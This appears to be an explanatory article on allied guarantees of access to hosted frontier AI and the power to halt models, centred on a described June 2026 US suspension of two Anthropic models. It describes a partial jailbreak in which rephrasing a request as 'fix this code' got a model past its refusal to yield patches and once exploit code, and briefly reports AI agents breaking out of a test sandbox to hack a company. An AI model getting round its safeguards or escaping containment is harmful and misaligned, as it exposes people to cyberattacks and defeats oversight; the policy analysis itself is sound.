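# Guaranteed access to frontier AI for allies and the power to halt dangerous models

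## Hosted AI models and the shutdown of June 2026

Guaranteed access to frontier AI is a proposed commitment by a government or developer to let another country keep using the most capable AI models. An emergency halt is the rapid suspension of such a model, some of its functions, or some users' access because of a suspected serious danger. Allied countries want guaranteed access, while governments and developers want to keep the power to halt models. These aims conflicted in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and customers everywhere lost access to both the same evening.

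### Hosted and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so a model that qualifies in June may no longer qualify by December. Every such model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces through training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design has the complete working model.

Most of the leading American models are hosted, meaning they stay on their supplier's servers and people use them over a network. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, explains that the customer sends a prompt and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Reddie, who directs a security research lab at Berkeley, observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the weights stay in the United States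 and only access to the model's abilities travels abroad. A supplier can therefore stop serving a hosted model to one customer or to all of them at any moment.

Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model can be downloaded and run on anyone's own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. This appeals to countries that worry about losing their supply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. But open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones, most clearly, according to RUSI, in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit software flaws. And if an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can shut it down centrally.

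### Safeguards, jailbreaks and two kinds of danger

Developers add safeguards to a hosted model to keep it from helping with dangerous work. Anthropic trains its models to decline certain requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the answer when a request or reply looks harmful. In addition, it searches past traffic for patterns of abuse. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" irritates users but lets fewer dangerous requests through.

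A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin, and narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours, worry security teams most. Nobody yet knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched the models in question, and Reddie calls a jailbreak-proof model an unattainable standard in practice, at least as of June 2026.

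Two dangers could justify halting a model. One is misuse, such as a person getting a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is a model acting against its operators' intentions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites a case in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company.

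The distinction affects what kind of halt would help. Misuse needs a malicious user, so a supplier may be able to deal with it by shutting out some users or blocking some functions. A model that works against its operators is dangerous whoever uses it, including the developer's own staff, so limiting access to trusted customers does not remove the danger. The June case concerned misuse. Anthropic had rated misaligned behaviour in the new models as low in its launch-day tests, about the same as in their predecessor, and the officials who later explained the order talked about jailbreaks and hostile users.

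### Who can switch a model off

Three parties can cut off a country's access. One is the developer, which can act on its own judgment or at someone's request. Some weeks before the June order, US officials asked Anthropic to stop serving an earlier Mythos model to a foreign telecommunications company, and Anthropic quickly complied, according to a source close to the company cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

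The supplier state, whose law governs the developer, can order the developer to cut off access to a model. So can a regulator in the importing state, whose people and government use the model from abroad. In the European Union that regulator is the AI Office. RUSI describes its powers under the EU's AI Act to demand documents and evaluate models, and Article 93 of the Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A European regulator can end Europeans' access to a model, but it cannot keep a model running if Washington wants it stopped.

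### The launch and the order, June 9 to 12

Anthropic had restricted access to its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a dozen American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the flaws. It then extended access to some 40 more US companies, and later to another 111 organisations, many of them overseas, on a list approved by the administration. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

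That model came out on Tuesday, June 9, under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with some of its safeguards removed. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

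According to the launch announcement, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first look. CyberScoop, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic did not specify whether anyone had found partial jailbreaks.

Researchers at Amazon found a partial one within about two days. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier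 model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other firms called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is still unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Sources on the company's side describe an unexpected call at 1 p.m. that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Later commentary did not reconcile the two accounts. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had pleaded with the company for hours and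 turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order rested on export-control law, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers hosted models. The order also covered "deemed exports", which meant that giving a foreigner inside the United States access to the technology counted as sending it abroad, so the restrictions applied to many of Anthropic's own employees.

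Anthropic shut down both models for every customer, a step Lutnick had not ordered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said it had to do this to be sure of complying. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models remained available.

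Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an online service rarely knows its users' citizenship. Reddie remarks in passing, however, that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Read literally, the order applied only to foreigners and would not have stopped an American criminal from using the jailbreak. It removed the suspected danger only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and so shut off access for everyone.

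### The return, June 26 to July 1

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, with the controls still in place.

Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, when he wrote to Anthropic again to say that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. His letter, which Reddie quotes, dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, to vetted American organisations, while the more heavily guarded public version remained unavailable. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls on June 30, it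 was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's foreign partners. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only at the start of June.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide on July 1. The company had trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique during that time, and it promised to cooperate more closely with the government on testing future models.

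### What the jailbreak did

The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises what she wrote. The researchers gave Fable some software with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues but produced patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned the output into scripts that could test those patches.

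The worry is that an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. According to Anthropic, in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. As Moussouris describes it, the technique did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos famous, which is to find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help.

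Anthropic's main argument is that weaker models could do the same work. It ran the same material through several of them and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model tested. If that is right, the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not have got from the fallback model.

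Anthropic is a heavily interested party. It had filed to list its shares on the stock market and wanted its best product back. Moussouris came to the matter through Anthropic, and she signed an open letter calling for the government to rescind the controls. That letter is nonetheless the best outside support the comparison has. About 100 security professionals signed it, including people from Nvidia, Google and Sophos, and they stated that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models can do much the same kind of code review. The signers defend systems for a living, though, and they lose a good tool when a model like Fable disappears.

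The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which Anthropic itself describes as relatively simple. Showing that a weaker model can find easy flaws does not show what the same three words would have led Fable to find in harder code. Anthropic plainly considers that the more important question. In an account of its safeguards published after the models returned, it said Fable should refuse "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and it classed the repair of simple or already known flaws as benign. The published results place Amazon's examples in the benign category or close to it, but they do not establish that the technique would have worked only for such cases.

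Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was half right, since Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but concedes that it also stops more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, which will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, according to its documentation. Within three months, Anthropic was openly permitting roughly the activity that had set off a worldwide shutdown.

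### The dispute over the evidence

The government's side of the case is harder to assess because little of it is public. An official confirmed to reporters that Commerce had sent the letter, but the department did not publish the text, which Bloomberg released on June 16. The letter does not identify the military or intelligence uses that the models were supposed to enable. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the most detailed early account in a post on X. According to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it. Much of the rest of the government's account came from anonymous officials.

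Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added a few details in sworn testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's call, but he said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. There had been no review across departments, and he said the law did not require one. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce.

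This appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong, but both could be true. CAISI may have run those tests only after June 12, or it may have thought the safeguards strong and the model too dangerous regardless. Its report would settle the matter, but the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase and Kessler's allusion to it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), written in late July, still listed as unclear the technical details of Amazon's claims and whether any third party had validated them.

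Anthropic's comparison does not answer the government's best argument, which concerns the model's overall capability rather than this particular bypass. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku can find the same easy flaw. Fable has strong attack capabilities that its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic itself had warned that the model could cause serious damage without those safeguards, and somebody got past some of them within two days using a three-word request. A minor bypass is some evidence that more serious ones exist. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the bypass gave access to anything dangerous, and here the public material favours Anthropic. The researchers got patches and, in one case, code demonstrating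 an exploit, which Anthropic says every weaker model it tested could also produce. Nobody has shown publicly that the researchers obtained anything worse.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless, a lawyer who advises on export controls, sets out the reading most favourable to the government and calls it persuasive. On that reading, a fast and sweeping suspension was the system working as designed. Export controls have long covered software and know-how as well as goods. If officials think a jailbreak might give foreign users a cyber weapon, "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later".

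This reading seems right, or at least defensible, for the evening of June 12. Officials had a report from a serious company about a three-day-old model. They could not know how quickly attackers would pick up the technique, and a hosted model, unlike a leaked one, can be switched off and later restored. The reading fits the next two and a half weeks much less well. Stopping first makes sense only if somebody then adjudicates, and the central factual question, whether other public models could find the same flaws, was not hard to start on. Anthropic reported on the night of the order that they could. Nothing made public since explains why checking this took until the end of the month, or why the halt had to cover every foreign user of both models in the meantime.

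Information that is not public might explain the White House's decision. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a more serious concern than the jailbreak and would better explain a rule about foreigners. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

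Retaliation is another possible motive for the June order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order. Rasser does not rest his own argument on the retaliation theory, but he thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part.

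A halt is a safety withdrawal if the decision-maker orders it because it believes the model is dangerous, and a pretextual cut-off if the decision-maker cites safety but has another purpose, such as pressure in a trade dispute. The public record does not settle which kind the June order was, and an ally that lost both models that evening could not tell. A promise of access does not reassure allies if the supplier state can drop it at will, but it may keep a dangerous model running if nobody can ever suspend it.

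## What a guarantee of access can promise

A guarantee of access can commit a government or a developer to different things. An ally might want a particular model kept running, the same treatment as American customers, an exemption from export restrictions, or only an explanation and a hearing when access stops. These promises bind different parties, and some make it much harder than others to stop a dangerous model.

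### Four promises

| Promise | Who can give it | What would breach it | Room left for an emergency halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted supply of a named service | Developer and supplier state, each for its own conduct | Any interruption the agreement does not excuse | None, unless the agreement has a carve-out (a clause saying when a promise does not apply) |
| Access parity | Developer, for what it sells openly; supplier state, for the restrictions it imposes | An ally gets a model later, in a weaker version or on worse terms than the home market | Complete, so long as the home market loses the model too |
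| Exemption from export restrictions | Supplier state only | The state applies a restriction to an approved country or firm, or strikes it off the list outside the agreed rules | The developer can still withdraw the model, and the state can halt it for everyone if its law allows, but it cannot cut off approved foreigners alone |
| Procedure only | Developer or supplier state, for its own decisions | A cut-off without the promised reasons, notice or review | Complete, though advance notice costs time |

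Most people would take "guaranteed access" to mean uninterrupted supply, which is the hardest of these promises to keep. Anthropic could sign a contract to keep Fable 5 running in Britain for two years, but the Commerce Department would still have the power to stop it. The US government could promise not to use that power, but a private company could still retire an old model. An importing state that wanted continuity would need commitments from both the company and the US government. Those commitments would also have to name the right service. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three months after Fable 5, so a promise that named Fable 5 would soon have covered an outdated product.

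Ordinary customers have no such guarantee. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in an essay on importing AI that no country should rely on standard subscriptions or API access, in which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. Customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access, and the sellers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and range of models.

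Access parity gives an ally the same models on the same terms as the supplier's home market. It does not guarantee continuity, because the ally loses any model that the home market loses. The protection is political, since a government that can hurt an ally only by hurting its own companies will think harder before doing it. Leicht divides an importer's risks into being gouged (higher prices or a weakened version), pinched (less supply when computing capacity is short) and cut off. A parity clause could address all three, but pinching would be hard to prove. He notes that exporters can always claim a shortage that the contract does not cover, as oil producers do.

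An exemption works only if someone can tell who qualifies. On June 12 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so exempting British citizens from the order would probably not have helped them. Organisations are easier to identify, because a developer knows which one holds an account. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls on June 26, he exempted named organisations and their foreign employees. A list of approved firms is therefore usable today for hosted models, but a list of approved countries needs identity checks that Anthropic lacked in June.

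A supplier state gives up least by promising only a procedure. It could promise written reasons for a withdrawal, notice before it takes effect, and a later review. These would not keep a model running, but prompt reasons would at least have helped allies judge whether safety was the real reason for the June order or a pretext for cutting them off.

### Commercial, restricted and government access

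The value of a promise also depends on the kind of access it covers. Commercial access covers products that anyone in the home market can buy, such as Fable 5. Restricted access covers models that a developer gives only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos under Project Glasswing. Government use covers work for ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies, often under separate contracts.

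Leicht drew this distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes a podcast on AI policy. He considers commercial parity a reasonable request. If Washington lets every American firm use a model without close checks on who the customers are, he says, "it can't be that bad". For restricted models, foreign firms would first have to meet security standards. He expects the US government to set these standards, which would cover the firms' computer systems, general security and ties to China. Parity in government use is even harder to negotiate because it directly involves national security.

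His argument about commercial models is good but has a gap. American police can arrest an American who misuses a model, but often not a hacker abroad. So a government could leave a model on sale at home and still worry about foreign users without contradicting itself. It would need some confidence that foreigners could not buy access through an American account, which would be hard to establish.

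### The June order

Leicht calls the Fable shutdown a "red herring" in the debate about access. He told 80,000 Hours, apparently while the model was still offline, that nobody had access to it, so British users had no less than Americans and the episode was "perfectly compliant with access parity in some way". He is right about Fable if parity concerns outcomes.

The order discriminated openly, since it restricted only foreigners. In the same interview, Leicht describes the scenario that parity should prevent, in which Washington allows a model on the US market but bars it from others. He expects this to be rare when security fears are serious, because a frightened government would not leave the model on sale at home. Yet Lutnick's letter allowed the model to stay on sale in the US, and a developer with a good identity check could have complied by cutting off only foreigners.

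An importing state would therefore want a parity clause that forbids discriminatory restrictions as well as unequal results. The June order would have breached such a clause as soon as it took effect. But Washington could cure the breach by extending the order to Americans, which would still leave foreign users without a model.

Mythos 5 is a simpler case of unequal access. Vetted American organisations got it back first, and Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. This would have broken a promise of parity for restricted models unless the agreement let Washington restore service at home first, which a supplier state might well ask for.

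The shutdown would have breached any supply promise that had no safety exception. An exemption for approved firms would have kept the order from applying to them, although Anthropic might still have shut everything down for a few days while it worked out how to comply. The order would have broken almost any promise about procedure, because Lutnick gave no explanation and Anthropic had at most a few hours' warning.

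### GPT-5.6 and the limits on Mythos

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages in June because of government concerns, and describes the administration's approach as an ad hoc licensing regime. Most of the promises would not have helped an ally in this case. A supply promise protects an existing service, and GPT-5.6 was not yet one. An exemption from export restrictions does not help when Washington has asked for a slower release without imposing a formal restriction. A promise of reasons and review would apply only if it covered informal requests as well as orders.

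Parity could apply, depending on who had access in the early stages. If American firms get a model in June and European ones in July, Europe has had worse terms for a month even though it ends up with the same product. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht worries about longer leads, of perhaps four to twelve months, which a country could use to build a compounding advantage in research and software. A few weeks would matter much less, but a parity clause with no date would permit a long delay.

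Access to Mythos was unequal from the start. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that at first only a few countries, including the UK, could even evaluate it. No European bank had it by mid-June, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). On July 1, about a month after the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, a Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos. He told Axios that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

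Commercial parity did not cover any of this, because an ordinary American company could not buy Mythos either. Parity for restricted models would cover it, but comparing the number of American and foreign operators with access would be a poor test. Anthropic could turn down a foreign operator for having insecure networks without breaching parity, provided it would turn down an American one for the same reason. The promise would have to be that the same criteria apply to everyone, and an ally could check this only if the criteria were public.

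One known refusal shows why the scope of an exemption matters. Some weeks before the June order, Anthropic stopped serving a foreign telecommunications company at Washington's request. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that access for South Korea's SK Telecom, apparently the same company, had helped prompt the controls. He said the administration alleged that the company had ties to China. Because South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, a country-level exemption would presumably have protected the company. A firm-level exemption would have let Washington exclude it without excluding Korea.

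### What allies have asked for and received

The most concrete proposal came up at the G7 summit in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Delegates discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Diplomats told Reuters that it would exempt a limited number of partners, which could be countries or companies, from the ban on foreign users. Such an exemption is the third promise in the table.

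The summit's results did not include it. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders' joint statement of June 17 asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. President Emmanuel Macron of France said he expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks. The controls ended within two weeks, but for everyone, and no ally received a standing exemption.

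The EU sought guaranteed access next, when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy. By the summer of 2026, the initiative had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The European Commission signed for the EU on June 25 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington for the signing, and his first request was for guarantees of future access to American chips and models.

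He went home without them, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Washington did informally assure the EU that its members would not have to copy US export controls on chips, for instance on the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. That assurance covered Europe's own exports, and the administration gave none about American exports.

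The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which Viola's side signed, lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which members should work together. Its signatories also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy. This is the closest Washington has come to signing an access promise with a group of allies, and it is very weak. It commits governments only to try, does not define trusted partners or specify who decides, and contains no procedure for a member that loses access. The June controls were still barring Europeans from Fable on the day the EU signed, and it would be difficult to argue that they breached the declaration.

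In July the White House began using a trusted-partner programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI scheme, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. By September companies badly wanted to join Gold Eagle, since members get the most advanced models before the public does. The administration had not published the list of members, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes the uncertainty outside government about how the programme worked.

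A place on an unpublished list is only permission, and if it is withdrawn, the holder cannot show that anyone broke a rule. Gold Eagle also changed what a developer can offer. Before July, Anthropic could in principle have promised an ally's banks a place in Glasswing and kept the promise until Washington intervened, but it now needs approval before it can make that promise.

Two declarations followed in November. On November 9, nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The United States did not sign. The declaration's opening paragraph affirms a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but this is an aspiration, and no signatory undertakes to keep any country supplied. The developers that signed do commit to build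 mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

Six days later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, an expansion of Pax Silica, with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that how the members will carry out any of it remains open.

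The published accounts describe access only in general terms. The signatories stressed "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release. They also agreed that diversified supply chains help countries keep access to critical technology. Much more of the text is about protecting technology. It defines sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage, and it calls for stronger enforcement against "undue access". A model like Mythos easily fits that definition, so a government could cite the declaration to justify restricting foreign use.

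European governments hesitated before the signing, objecting to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were still expected to sign within days, according to the Financial Times, as cited by the Chinese news site Guancha in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The Guancha article adds that the declaration creates no common control list or binding export regime. As of early December 2026, no ally is publicly known to hold a binding version of any of the four promises for frontier models.

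### The American case for discretion

The United States has serious reasons not to guarantee access in advance, since the guarantee would cover models nobody has built yet. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. Its successors may be better at this. Every additional organisation with access is another place where an intruder could get in or an employee could pass the model's output to somebody else, and American officials cannot inspect a foreign bank as they can an American one. If an attacker then used the model against American hospitals or power stations, the United States would bear the damage.

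Discretion over access also gives Washington leverage. Allies with assured access have less reason to tighten security or cut ties with Chinese suppliers, and conditional access is one way to make them do both. The administration has been open about wanting other countries to side with it. In August the State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of a June statement on AI to choose between the American-led coalition and Beijing's rival framework, according to *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). An unconditional guarantee would let a country take American models while working with China on everything else.

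In a blog post that Reiners cites, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State who runs Pax Silica, dismissed Europe's wish for technological independence as backward and counterproductive. His case is stronger than that summary suggests. According to 观察者网, he told the Financial Times that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, and that Pax Silica's members accept shared responsibility for securing them. If no country owns the whole supply chain, a country that tries to duplicate it will spend a great deal on an inferior copy.

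Leicht, who wants allies to bargain hard with Washington, agrees with much of this. He thinks countries other than the United States and China are very unlikely to build frontier models, and he warns that governments may force their own firms to use worse products to keep a national champion in business. An ally that follows Helberg's advice gets better tools for less money, at least while the supply lasts.

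Helberg's argument is weaker on supply. When he opened the second Pax Silica summit on June 25, he said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports. By then, the Commerce Department had been restricting his guests' access to two models for 13 days. Mutual dependence is also unequal, because the United States can stop a hosted model in an evening, while a Dutch refusal to ship chip-making machines would take months to hurt anyone in America. Helberg is probably right that Europe should not try to own everything, but his argument leaves open what a European hospital should do if it suddenly loses access to its model.

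### The case for assurances

At Evian, Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's own commercial interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. Stargardter also reports an argument from Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, that letting Europeans use the best models helps both sides because Europe's and America's financial systems are interconnected. A European bank that cannot find its own software flaws is a danger to the American banks it deals with. The American case tends to leave out this security argument for access.

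Reiners thinks the fear that Washington will use a "kill switch" against Europe is overblown. He calls the June order a kneejerk reaction with the only tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce allies, it could do so without ordering the country's most profitable companies to stop selling. But the fear still shapes European policy. It pushes the EU and Canada to look for alternatives together, and it makes open-weight Chinese models attractive because nobody can recall them. He rates these models as comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. The comparison is too generous at the frontier but fair for a lot of everyday work.

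He also points out that the administration has accepted this reasoning elsewhere. In 2025 it relaxed controls on sales of Nvidia chips to China, arguing that denying them would only hand the market to Huawei, the Chinese rival. By the same reasoning, losing customers in Germany should matter too. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a strategy that Leicht and three colleagues wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar position from the exporter's side. It urges Washington to become the default supplier to its allies before China can offer a credible alternative, and to use diplomacy to address their worries about sovereignty.

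The events of the summer count against the strong form of Macron's claim. The EU joined Pax Silica while the controls were in force and without the guarantee it had asked for, which suggests that American leverage works quite well in the short run. Buyers will put up with an unreliable seller when they have no better alternative, but that may change. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, a Canadian developer that would gain from a shift away from American suppliers, told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't".

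Much of the disagreement is about how much security Washington would give up by guaranteeing access, which depends on the model. For a model on open sale at home, a power to exclude only foreigners adds little security, for the reasons Leicht gives, so promising allies commercial parity would seem to sacrifice little. For a restricted model, the power to exclude matters a great deal, and a blanket exemption for a whole country would be hard to defend. Published criteria for individual firms would serve allies better than the present list and would still let Washington refuse an insecure applicant. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something along these lines, telling Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

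### Compute for access

An ally that cannot get a promise of access from Washington may seek one from a developer. Leicht calls his version of this deal "compute for access". Running a model for customers takes large amounts of computing power, and the leading developers are short of it. An importing state offers a developer sites, electricity and quick permits for new data centres. In return, the developer guarantees the country access to its models on terms at least as good as those in the US commercial market. So if Fable 5 goes on sale in the United States, it also goes on sale in every country that has provided Anthropic with a data centre.

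The offer is attractive only if the country can build data centres quickly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says a big data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months, and he thinks a country that can deliver a gigawatt in one to two years has a strong bargaining position. Developers might also want to spread their risks beyond one country, including the risk of a backlash against data centres at home, but they cannot wait four years for a data centre abroad.

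Leicht's essay describes a fuller arrangement than a single swap. Governments would back a long-term framework with each developer. It would cover services for the state and set guarantees for private firms' contracts under it. The country would deal with several developers and keep its own software flexible enough to change models. Leicht claims that this limits the damage from a cut-off, but not that it removes the risk.

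Nobody has yet struck the full bargain. The United Arab Emirates struggled to persuade Washington to let it import chips, so it lacked the leverage to demand models as well. Stargate Norway, an OpenAI data-centre project, had the beginnings of such a deal, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over the building. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he expects future agreements to include access terms.

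The bargain also does not solve the June problem. A developer can promise parity in its own decisions, but it remains subject to American law wherever its servers are, and an export order would override the contract. Leicht responds that developers with money at stake abroad would lobby Washington for an exemption. That could help with a trade restriction but would help less in a real emergency, and he concedes that for restricted models, shared security standards matter more than data centres.

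Leicht prefers developers to governments as partners partly because of what happened to Britain. Data centres were a main part of the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal, which his essay describes as perhaps the closest thing to a national compute-for-access arrangement. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States brought food safety standards into the negotiations in December 2025. OpenAI then backed away from its part of the data-centre plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and the deal stalled.

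He concludes that a promise from Washington is only as safe as the ally's relations with Washington on every other subject. That is fair, but OpenAI, a private company, also left, and it did so because of its costs, not a dispute with Britain over food. Apparently nothing in the arrangement made leaving expensive enough to stop it.

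## What makes an emergency halt credible

Most of the promises an ally might obtain leave some room for an emergency halt, but that room is useful only if the halt is credible. A halt is credible when someone has the technical means to stop the model, someone has the legal authority to order the halt, and the decision-maker is willing to accept the consequences. In June the technical means worked very well, taking both models offline within five hours of the letter. The legal authority was much less certain. Willingness is a separate problem that depends on incentives, including any that an access guarantee creates.

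### From one blocked behaviour to a total shutdown

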